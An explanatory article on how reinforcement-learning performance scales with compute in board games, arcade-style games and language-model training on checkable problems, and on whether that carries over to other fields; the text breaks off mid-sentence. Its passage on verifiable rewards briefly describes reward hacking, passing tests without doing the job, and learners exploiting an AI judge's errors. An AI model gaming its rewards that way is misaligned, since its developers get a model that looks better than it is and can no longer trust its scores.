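# Does the scaling of reinforcement learning in games carry over to software, science and negotiation?

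## What a closed game gives a learner, and three things "transfer" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making better-scored behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, the more familiar approach, a system imitates correct answers that people supply. RL needs only a way to score attempts, which games provide. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, when specialists thought such a result was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Researchers have since found that playing strength in board games rises in a regular way with the computing power, or compute, used in training. This pattern may not hold in software engineering, scientific research and negotiation, where feedback is noisier, slower or more expensive than the result of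 a board game. Much depends on how the training works and what the game contributes to it.

### Learning from a score

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of five, and whoever removes the last match wins. A learner moves first against an opponent who chooses at random. The learner's policy, the rule that chooses its next action, is a short table giving the probability of taking two matches for each number left. Every probability starts at 50%. One complete game is called an episode (or rollout), after which the learner receives a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

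Each probability p is calculated from a number θ, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ = 0 means 50%. After the game, the training program adjusts the θ for each pile size the learner faced. If the learner took two, θ changes by 0.1 × reward × (1 − p). If it took one, θ changes by −0.1 × reward × p. A win after taking two from the full pile therefore moves θ from 0 to 0.05 and the probability from 50% to about 51.2%. A loss after taking one from that pile has the same effect.

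If all later moves are still random, opening with two matches wins 75% of games and opening with one wins 37.5%, so over thousands of episodes the table comes to favour two. Two is the right opening because it leaves three matches, and the player who opened can then win with careful play whatever the opponent does.

Any single episode can mislead, though. Suppose the learner correctly takes two matches, the opponent takes one, and the learner then blunders by taking one of the last two. The learner loses, and the update makes both of its moves less likely, including the good one. Such errors average out only over many episodes, which is why RL needs so many. A larger game like chess has far too many positions for a table, so its policy is a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Each update changes all of them slightly.

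A random opponent also stops being useful fairly soon, since habits that beat a careless player fail against a careful one. The usual solution is self-play, in which the learner trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In 2017 the AI company OpenAI set simulated humanoid robots against each other at sumo wrestling and football, and they learned to tackle, duck and feint. By then an early bonus for standing and moving had been phased out, and the only reward was for winning. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* says that self-play keeps the environment at "the right difficulty" for the learner to improve. But some robots adapted so closely to one rival that they failed against any other, and the team had to rotate in several opponents, including old versions. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes another advantage of self-play, which is that the examples improve along with the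 player, whereas a supervised system can be no better than its examples.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, shows the loop at full size. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each training move the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. How often it visits each move yields a second set of probabilities, π, and these are better than the network's own. When the game ends with result z, training reduces the quantity

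(z − v)² − π · log p

The training loss has two main terms, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the network's estimate of the game's result towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search. The improved network then plays both sides of the next games, where its search starts from better estimates and move choices.

### Putting a number on strength

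Playing strength has no natural unit, so researchers borrow the Elo score from chess, a rating whose differences predict results. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the stronger player should score 1/1.316, or 76%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 gives ten wins in eleven.

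A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from training compute, model size or amount of data. As Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, researchers can run a series of small experiments and extrapolate to one that would take more compute than they have. Many scaling laws are power laws, which the Elo scale tends to hide, as Neumann and Gros (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. If each player has a strength γ, and A's expected score against B is γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B), then a player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. If strength grows as compute to the power α, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same 400 × α points, so a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a straight line.

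Elo has limits that matter outside board games. It is relative, so adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. Jones fixed the scale by giving perfect play a rating of zero, which is possible only where something can play perfectly. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If three rock-paper-scissors players always showed rock, paper and scissors respectively, they would get equal ratings, and Elo would predict even matches although every result is certain. Most importantly, Elo needs contestants. For a set of programming or mathematics problems, researchers usually report a pass rate instead, which is the share solved in one attempt. The pass rate cannot go above 100%, and it depends on which problems are in the set. The same improvement may therefore appear as a straight line in Elo and a curve in pass rate.

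### Five things that come with the board

A closed game is a task with fixed, known rules, a complete simulator and an exact final score. It gives a learner five things to train with, and AlphaZero used all of them.

The rules stay fixed between practice and match. Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaZero was given no knowledge of chess beyond its rules, but having the exact rules is a large advantage. With them, the program could work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise when a game was over and score the result, which is all it needed to look ahead.

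Each copy of a closed game takes little compute, and many copies can run in parallel. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 specialised chips. Played one after another at an hour each, those games would take about 5,000 years. Jones could run about a thousand matches of the board game Hex per second on a single graphics card.

In a closed game, a program can reset to any earlier position as many times as needed and try a different move with nothing else changed.

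Each game also ends with an exact, indisputable score of +1, 0 or −1. The opponent improves with the learner because the learner plays against itself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), has a shorter list that requires any practice environment to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. He reasonably leaves out the opponent, since many closed games have a single player. Those games need another way to set the difficulty, such as generating new levels as the player improves.

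An open-ended domain is a field of real work with no complete simulator and no agreed exact score. The table describes how each field is structured, before any results.

| A closed game has | Software | Science | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known rules | Yes for the programming language; no for what users want | Nature's laws hold still, but people know them only in part | Some law and custom; the parties can change the agenda as they go |
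| Cheap parallel copies | Yes for most programs | Yes for calculation and simulation; no for laboratory work | Only with simulated counterparts |
| Exact resets | Yes for an isolated program; no for a live service with real customers | Yes in simulation; a used sample is gone | No: the other side remembers |
| An exact score | In part: tests cover what their writers thought of | For a proof or a known value; seldom for the worth of an idea | For the price, perhaps; not for trust or the next deal |
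| An opponent that improves with the learner | None, unless someone builds a generator of harder tasks | None: nature does not adapt | Yes in form, though a copy may not bargain as people do |

Of the three, negotiation looks the most like a game because it has two sides. But one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and two copies of a program negotiating with each other could settle into conventions that no human counterpart shares.

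A field without an exact score can still supply a reward, but a less convenient one. The most convenient reward is an exact score, as at the end of a chess game, where scoring well and reaching the goal are the same thing. Next is an automatic test, in which a program runs the code or compares an answer with a stored one. Both are verifiable rewards, scores that a program can compute reliably from the outcome. Training language models on verifiable rewards became a standard stage of development in 2025, according to a review by Karpathy that Willison (2025) also quotes. But a test is usually a proxy reward, which stands in for the real goal and can differ from it. Passing the tests without doing the job is called reward hacking. Where no test exists, another AI model can judge the attempt quickly and cheaply, but it makes errors that the learner may come to exploit. Human judges are slower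 and more expensive, they disagree with one another, and a plausible bad answer can fool them too. The least convenient reward is the outcome months later, such as whether the software kept working, the drug worked or the client came back. This may be the truest measure, but it is a poor training signal because few such outcomes ever arrive and each one follows from hundreds of decisions.

A task's place in this order can change. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from the observation that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve, while others are harder to check. A scientific hypothesis, for example, takes minutes to propose and perhaps years to verify. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program in advance. Wei's "law" is that the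 ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He asks for five things: an objective truth, quick checks, many checks at once, little noise, and a graded score that can rank one good answer above another. Chess does well on the first four and rather badly on the last, since a narrow loss and a rout both count −1. Self-play makes up for much of that, because the result against an equal opponent is uncertain, so even a bare win or loss carries information.

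### Curve, method and skill

The claim that results from games "transfer" can mean three things. Transfer of the curve means that the same scaling formula holds in the new domain, so a given increase in compute produces a predictable gain there too. Transfer of the method means that the same training procedure works once engineers rebuild it around the new domain's tasks and rewards. Transfer of the skill means that ability learned in one domain helps in another without training from scratch. One kind of transfer can occur without the others. A company might find that RL trains a good programming assistant, but that the gains flatten early at a low ceiling (the limit that a training recipe's performance approaches as compute increases) and the assistant negotiates no better than before.

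AlphaZero makes it unusually easy to tell method from skill, because Silver and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They first had to remove the parts of their earlier Go program that suited only Go. They dropped its assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss, so that AlphaZero could allow for draws. They also stopped exploiting the fact that Go's rules are unaffected by rotating or reflecting the board, which doesn't help in chess because pawns move only forward. The settings were then identical across the three games, except that the team scaled the random noise used to encourage exploration to the usual number of legal moves. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, and eight to Elmo, the shogi champion. It won 60 against an earlier version of its Go predecessor.

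So the method carried over but the skill did not, since the team trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random parameters. This was partly because the games' boards and moves are encoded differently. The Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 points as input and has 362 possible moves, while the chess network takes 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and has 4,672, so neither can take the other's board as input. Plaat draws the same distinction: the algorithm is general, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. All three games have two players, open information and all five of the supplies above, so AlphaZero's success is little evidence about a field where one or two of them are missing.

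DeepMind later tried to train transferable skill directly. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates its own games, with tasks neither too hard nor too easy for the current player. The final agents had played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They earned some reward in all but a handful of the generated games held back for testing, and those few were impossible even for people. With 30 minutes of extra training, they could also learn complex new tasks that agents starting from nothing failed to learn. Skill did transfer, but within one family of games with the same physics and the same kind of body. In Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, Nathan Lambert similarly complained that the world of the project's successor was still closed. He warned of a "games effect", in which researchers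 mistake solving a closed environment for progress towards a goal with no upper limit.

AlphaZero's results don't show whether chess, shogi and Go follow one scaling law or three. Training ran for 700,000 steps in each game, and the program overtook Elmo at shogi in under two hours, Stockfish at chess in four, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in eight. But those opponents were not equally strong, so the times aren't comparable. Finding out requires training many networks of different sizes on different budgets in one game, then doing the same in another. Jones did this for Hex on boards of increasing size, and Neumann and Gros did it for Connect Four and Pentago.

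## How playing strength grows with compute in games

A researcher can make the game of Hex harder by enlarging the board, without changing the rules. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies of each network during training, producing 2,800 players of very different strength, and rated them by playing about 700 million matches.

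### A straight line in Hex

For each board and amount of training compute, Jones kept the best rating that any network had reached. On every board, these ratings stay at the level of random play until training passes some minimum, then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute until they level off at perfect play. This upper limit is a real ceiling, since the best networks matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

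In the range where playing strength rises with compute, ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by about 118,000. Even so, a single graphics card could reach perfect play on the largest board in under three hours.

Jones's formula has one slope for all boards, so the common slope is partly an assumption. He got better evidence by fitting the formula only to small boards and using it to predict the results on larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit. Someone with little compute could therefore estimate how much compute a much harder version of the game would need. Jones also saw no sudden jumps in playing strength, which one might expect if a network had to discover a key insight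 by chance, though he cautions that their absence may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

### From the slope to the odds of winning

Because Elo is a logarithm of strength, the straight line means that strength grows as compute to a power α, which is the slope divided by 400. When player A, trained with C_A operations (single additions or multiplications), meets player B, trained with C_B, A's expected score is

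1/(1 + (C_B/C_A)^α).

As long as both players are still improving with more compute, their chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their training compute. A player with ten times its opponent's compute has the same chance of winning whether the two trained for ten minutes and one minute or for ten months and one month.

In Hex, α is 500/400, or 1.25. A player with twice the compute is 2^1.25 = 2.38 times as strong and should win 2.38/3.38, or 70%, of its games. With ten times the compute it should win 95%. Jones rounds the win rate for doubled compute to two-thirds and notes that this is the exact result in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. The resemblance suggests that Hex is a contest over who has the larger stock of strategies, but it is only approximate. Neumann and Gros point out that exactly two-thirds would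 mean α = 1, and they put the Hex data at about 1.3. Jones himself was prepared to call the resemblance luck.

Each additional 500 rating points takes ten times as much training as the previous 500. But compute can also go into playing, since a longer search before each move makes up for a weaker network. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training let a player keep the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to cut. A player's rating therefore depends on both its network and its search budget. For a network that will play only a few games, training less and searching longer may use less compute overall, because training happens once and search happens at every move.

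### Two more board games

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on two quite different games, Connect Four and Pentago. A player has at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, where every turn ends with the player rotating a quarter of the board. They trained each kind of network six times from different random starts and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. α was 0.55 in both games, which means that a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points, equivalent to a 78% score against an opponent with a tenth of the compute.

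The ratings again stopped rising near perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks came within ten points of a program that solves the game exactly. The largest Pentago networks came close to the rating of a strong player that took its early moves from a four-terabyte table of perfect moves.

Neumann and Gros also separated the size of the network from the amount of training. When training was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing the exponent for compute by the exponent for size gives 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, so the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large. The networks trained at each budget followed this rule closely. Training any network until it stopped improving was wasteful, since a larger one stopped early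 would have been stronger with the same compute.

Nobody knows why α in Hex is more than twice as large. The cause may be the game itself, or it may be that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, whereas Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Neumann and Gros also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning could shift the exponents. All three games have the straight line, but researchers have to measure its slope each time.

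### When the score rises unevenly

In a single-player game, the score may not rise evenly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses the example of Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter that gives 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20. The way the designers assigned points therefore makes the plot of score against compute bumpy.

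Hilton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train an agent of any size to the same average score with the same recipe. Suppose that reaching 10 points takes at least 100 units of compute and reaching 20 takes at least 130. An agent that averages 20 points then has an intrinsic performance of 130, however much compute its own training used. Its score is double that of an agent that averages 10, but its intrinsic performance is only 30% higher.

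Measured this way, learning follows a regular pattern:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent has taken in the game. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. Performance grows as a power of network size when experience is unlimited, because the second term on the right vanishes. It grows as a power of experience when the network is unlimited, because the first term vanishes.

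Hilton and colleagues fitted the formula to three arcade-style games at two levels of difficulty, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. It worked for all of them once the researchers excluded the beginning of training, but its constants differed widely between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits.

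One reason may be the delay between action and reward. An experiment on the digit task tested this by crediting each reward to a run of up to about 256 earlier answers, instead of only the latest. The number of attempts needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the length of the run. Longer delays mostly increased the training needed for a given result and left the exponent unchanged. If that held generally, open-ended work, with its long gaps between action and outcome, would have the same kind of curve as an arcade game but need much more training. The digit task is an easy test, though, since the digits are independent and the agent therefore never has to explore or plan.

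Because intrinsic performance is defined by compute, it always rises in step with compute and cannot predict what score an untried budget will produce. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting new levels of performance takes some other measure that happens to rise smoothly, and they found such a measure in two of their games. In Coinrun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one. In Dota 2, an Elo-like rating also followed the formula, except among the strongest agents, which the researchers suspect were nearing the best rating their kind of network could reach.

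### A tournament without opponents

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, October 2026) applied Elo ratings to Starpilot and Craftax, two games that have no opponent. Craftax is a survival and exploration game in which the player fights enemies and finds a way down through a series of floors. Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent cannot memorise one. The study used actor-critic, a standard learning method in which a network chooses actions and estimates how well things are going, without looking ahead.

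Every trained agent played the same 1,024 levels, set aside for testing. For each pair of agents, the one that scored higher on a level won it, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The team calculated Elo ratings from the win rates, with random play set at zero. The size of a win doesn't affect the ratings, so an uneven points system distorts them much less.

The team first tried 49 combinations of the two most important training settings, the size of each update and the amount of experience behind it, on several sizes of network at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 operations. They used the smaller budgets to fit formulas for how the best settings change with compute, then checked the formulas at 10^17. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot, against 32.3 for the best combination, and 63.5 in Craftax, against 64.8. The team then used the formulas to train networks of many sizes,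 ten times each, on budgets up to 10^18. They fitted the laws for network size and Elo to the budgets up to 10^17 and kept 10^18 as a test. Finally, they trained one size of network per game at 10^19 operations, a hundred times the largest budget used in the fits.

Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier studies of scaling in RL for fitting curves without testing their predictions. This is slightly unfair to Jones, who did predict results on larger boards, but neither he nor the others had tested a forecast for a much larger compute budget.

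For Starpilot the fitted law is

Elo = 240.97 × log₁₀(C) − 3186.

At 10^18 operations the logarithm is 18, so the law predicts 4,337 − 3,186, or about 1,151. At 10^19 it predicts about 1,392. Putting the difference, which is the slope of 241 points, into the Elo formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−241/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. When two agents play the same levels, the one with ten times the compute should do better on about 80% of them, counting ties as half. Craftax has a slope of 224, which gives 78%.

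| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | −40.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | +44.5 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | −80.2 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | −80.9 |

An error of 80 points means that an agent as strong as forecast would have beaten the real one on 61% of levels, which is close enough to be useful for planning an expensive training run. Forecasts from average score were much worse. In Starpilot a straight line fitted the small runs but missed the large ones, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

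The largest run in each game fell short of the scaling law's prediction. The agents trained at 10^18 and 10^19 were both sized according to the law, so comparing them is fair. In Starpilot, the tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points, against a predicted 241. In Craftax it added about 123, against a predicted 224. A gain of 123 points means winning 67% of levels against the smaller agent. One extra measurement per game is not enough to explain the shortfall. Playing strength may be starting to level off, as pass rates do when language models are trained with RL, or the settings may have been slightly wrong at 10^19, where nobody searched for better ones.

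The slopes for the single-player games, 224 in Craftax and 241 in Starpilot, are close to the 220 in Connect Four and Pentago, though far from the 500 in Hex. This similarity may not mean much, because a win in Pentago means beating an opponent who responds to every move, while a win in Starpilot means outscoring another agent that is playing alone. Zheng and colleagues also warn that Elo, being relative, may be less informative where the score itself has a meaning, such as how much of a job the agent has completed.

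### What the gains cost in experience

The largest Craftax agents reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. A good part of the improvement comes from more practice. The agents played 135 billion frames (single observations of the game), about 34 times the 4 billion played for the earlier record. Zheng and colleagues say this was deliberate, since they were trying to make the best use of compute and had no reason to save data.

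Their formula for network size implies that more compute also calls for more play. In Craftax, the best amount of computation per frame grows as total compute to the power 0.43, so the number of frames grows as total compute to the power 0.57. With ten times the compute, it is best to use a network that needs about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames. With a fast simulator, the extra play requires only chips and electricity. If the same scaling held in a laboratory or a negotiation with real people, each tenfold increase in compute would require nearly four times as many experiments or conversations.

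Two famous systems from the end of the 2010s used much more compute still. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, trained for 180 days over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) puts its compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, nearly 7,000 times the budget of the largest Craftax runs. According to OpenAI, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, up from about 10,000 years at an earlier stage. It made 7.5 decisions per second of game time, or roughly ten trillion in total. OpenAI attributed the victory, which followed losses to professionals in 2018, mainly to eight times more training compute.

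Hilton and colleagues crudely estimated that, in their one-against-one version of Dota 2, even a network of the ideal size trained from scratch would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same standard.

Playing strength at OpenAI also depended on more than compute. During those ten months the engineers changed the game version, the program's inputs and the network more than twenty times, and each time they carried the old network over into the new set-up. Berner and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch in the final set-up. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. The better set-up outweighed a fivefold difference in compute, an effect that scaling laws leave out because they describe what happens when only compute changes.

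DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II at about the same time as OpenAI Five learned Dota 2. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al.) describes a league of twelve agents that trained against one another and against earlier versions for 44 days. Each agent had 32 specialised chips, and the league produced almost 900 distinct players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Neither system learned from wins and losses alone. AlphaStar started from recordings of human games, and OpenAI Five earned extra rewards for intermediate gains, so pure self-play might have needed even more compute.

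### Where bigger networks play worse

In some games, a larger network can play worse even when there is enough compute to train it, contrary to what the laws so far imply. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero networks on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them. Strength rose with network size as the laws predict, then abruptly began to fall. The networks had not simply reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

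Neumann and Gros base their explanation on how often each position appears in training. In Connect Four the most common positions are openings, because all games start alike and then branch out. Networks learn common positions first, and openings are worth learning. In Oware and Checkers, pieces leave the board as the game goes on, so many different games reach the same small set of endgame positions. For example, two kings can be placed on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. In Oware, the 160 or so most common positions are all openings, but after that more than 80% come from the end of the game.

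These endings hardly matter for playing strength, since AlphaZero's search can find the right move on a nearly empty board with almost no help from the network. The larger networks used their extra capacity to learn them, but also became worse at openings. In the largest Oware network, accuracy on openings improved early in training and later declined, while accuracy on endings kept improving.

Forgetting is surprising in a larger network, and Neumann and Gros suggest that changing training targets cause it. The value of an opening position changes as the players improve, because a position that beginners usually draw may be a certain win for experts, while the value of an endgame position hardly changes. Other researchers had already found that changing targets can leave some of a network's neurons inactive, which would then harm its knowledge of openings in particular. This explanation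 is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from training did not solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers.

The training formula weights each position by how often it occurs, but a player's results depend on how much each position matters to the outcome. In Connect Four, the positions that occur most often also happen to matter most.

Zheng and colleagues found a different reversal in Craftax when they compared two network sizes at small amounts of compute. The larger network was ahead at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15.

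They trace this to the game's first floor, where the way down is always open. On every other floor, it opens only after the player defeats at least eight enemies. Fighting on the first floor therefore earns rewards but is unnecessary. Agents learn to fight first because the entrance is harder to reach, enclosed in a mountain of stone. Later they learn to reach the entrance, which earns more reward, and they stop fighting. Replacing one skill with another requires no extra capacity, so the smaller network has the advantage. It needs less compute per frame and can train on more frames with the same total. The success rates fit this account. Up to 10^14 operations, agents of both sizes rarely got into the dungeon below, and at 3 × 10^14 they got in while avoiding fights.

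The team sees a resemblance to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind identified in *Ray Interference* (2019). The problem arises only under two conditions. The skills must share parts of a network but require conflicting changes to them, so that progress on one sets the other back. The agent must also learn only from its own behaviour, so that it gets little practice at anything it does badly.

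Schaul and colleagues calculated exactly how learning proceeds in a tiny task with two situations and one right action in each. In reinforcement learning, the learning signal is proportional to J × (1 − J), where J is the probability of taking the right action. When a teacher supplies the right answers instead, it is proportional to 1 − J. At J = 1%, the signal is 0.0099 with reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a teacher, a hundred times stronger. So once the skill learned first has pushed the other down to 1%, the other recovers very slowly, and the total score plateaus for a long time. The plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network, and also when the learner received the right answers. With eight competing skills, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

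Zheng and colleagues present the link between the reversal and Craftax as a conjecture, and say another learning method might behave differently. The link is also their main reason for doubting that a single law could cover every RL environment. On their account, the reversal depended on where the game's designers put a door, how much reward they gave for a fight, and how one algorithm responded to both. Their fits for Craftax's training settings left out the 10^14 budget because the reversal broke the trend there. They could do that because they had run larger budgets and knew that the trend resumed. If a similar reversal lay just beyond the largest budget anyone had tried, the smaller runs would not reveal it.

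## How pass rates grow with compute when language models train on checkable problems

AlphaZero could start from random moves because even random players win some games. A language model can't learn mathematics from scratch this way, because random text almost never contains a correct answer and so almost never earns a reward. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, then usually give it some supervised training on worked solutions. They apply RL last, when the model already gets some problems right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that because nobody can yet do without this starting point, the useful question is how good it needs to be.

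An episode is now one written attempt at a problem. The model writes out its reasoning, often over thousands of tokens, and ends with a final answer that a program checks. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem. If a model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, with a reward of +1 for a correct attempt and −1 for an incorrect one, the average reward is −0.5. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, so a correct attempt counts as +1.5 and an incorrect one as −0.5. The update then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

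Unlike a self-play opponent, a set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. The model learns to solve some of them every time and may never solve others, so fewer and fewer problems affect its training.

### A curve that levels off

The largest public study of how this kind of training scales took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one graphics processor. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. After every 100 updates the model answered each of these 16 times, and the share of correct answers was its pass rate, R. They found that R follows the formula

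R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL so far, R₀ is the pass rate from which the curve starts, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at R₀ = 0.2 and levels off at A = 0.61, with the steepness B set to 1. When C equals C_mid, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.41/2, or 0.405. With ten times as much compute it is 0.2 + 0.41/1.1, or 0.573, and with a hundred times as much it is 0.606. The first tenfold increase therefore adds about 17 percentage points and the second about 3. Real curves were steeper. With B at 1.92, the value for the study's main recipe, the hypothetical model would reach 0.605 at ten times C_mid.

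Researchers who study pretraining normally fit a power law, here R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This agrees with Khatri and colleagues' formula once C is much larger than C_mid, but they wanted to predict the end of a long run from its earlier part. For their longest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, while starting the fit at 5,000 hours gave 74%. The pass rate levelled off near 65%, and their formula predicted 64.5% from either starting point.

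That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely matched the second. They did the same with Scout, a larger model, fitting the first 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000. Doubling the compute is a modest extrapolation, though, and in the longest run it came late in the curve. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The result is good evidence that the ceiling was real and that the formula gave the right value for it. It's weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a large improvement. Zheng and colleagues tested that by training game-playing agents with a hundred times the compute used for their fits.

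### What moves the ceiling

A recipe here means the choices made in training, such as how to calculate an update, how many answers to collect for each update, and when to cut off a long answer. Khatri and colleagues found that each recipe has its own ceiling on pass rate, which longer training doesn't raise, so a recipe that leads early can fall behind later.

Rounding errors lowered the ceiling in their system. One group of processors writes answers while another calculates updates, so the answers often come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. The update corrects for this by comparing the probabilities that the old and new copies assign to each token, but the two groups run different software, and small rounding differences distort the comparison. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling of the team's basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

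The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The versions' ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other, no more than the margin of error the team estimated by running ScaleRL three times. Returning to less precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the precise version still helped Scout. So the nine-point gain came from fixing a fragile recipe, and ScaleRL was robust enough that it hardly needed the fix. The choices did affect how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

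Larger changes to the set-up did raise the ceiling of ScaleRL itself:

| Set-up | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| More answers in each update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Trained on maths and code, tested on maths | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
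| Trained on maths and code, tested on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

With longer answers and larger updates, C_mid is about four times as high, so the gains take more compute to appear. Scout passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that much of what RL can achieve is determined before it starts. The last two rows describe one model trained on both subjects together. Its pass rates follow the same formula in each subject, but B is about half as large for code, so the model approaches its ceiling there much more gradually. As with the board games, the form of the curve carries over, but its constants have to be measured again.

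### When a curve looks like a straight line

Six months after the ScaleRL study, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported a simpler pattern. Pass@1 and Pass@16, the shares of problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 16, grew log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of percentage points, with no levelling off. Meta calls the gains "smooth" and "predictable", which matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a larger run.

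The two patterns can come from the same curve. Near C_mid the ScaleRL formula is almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. For the invented model above, the line with the same slope at that point rises by 23.6 points for every tenfold increase:

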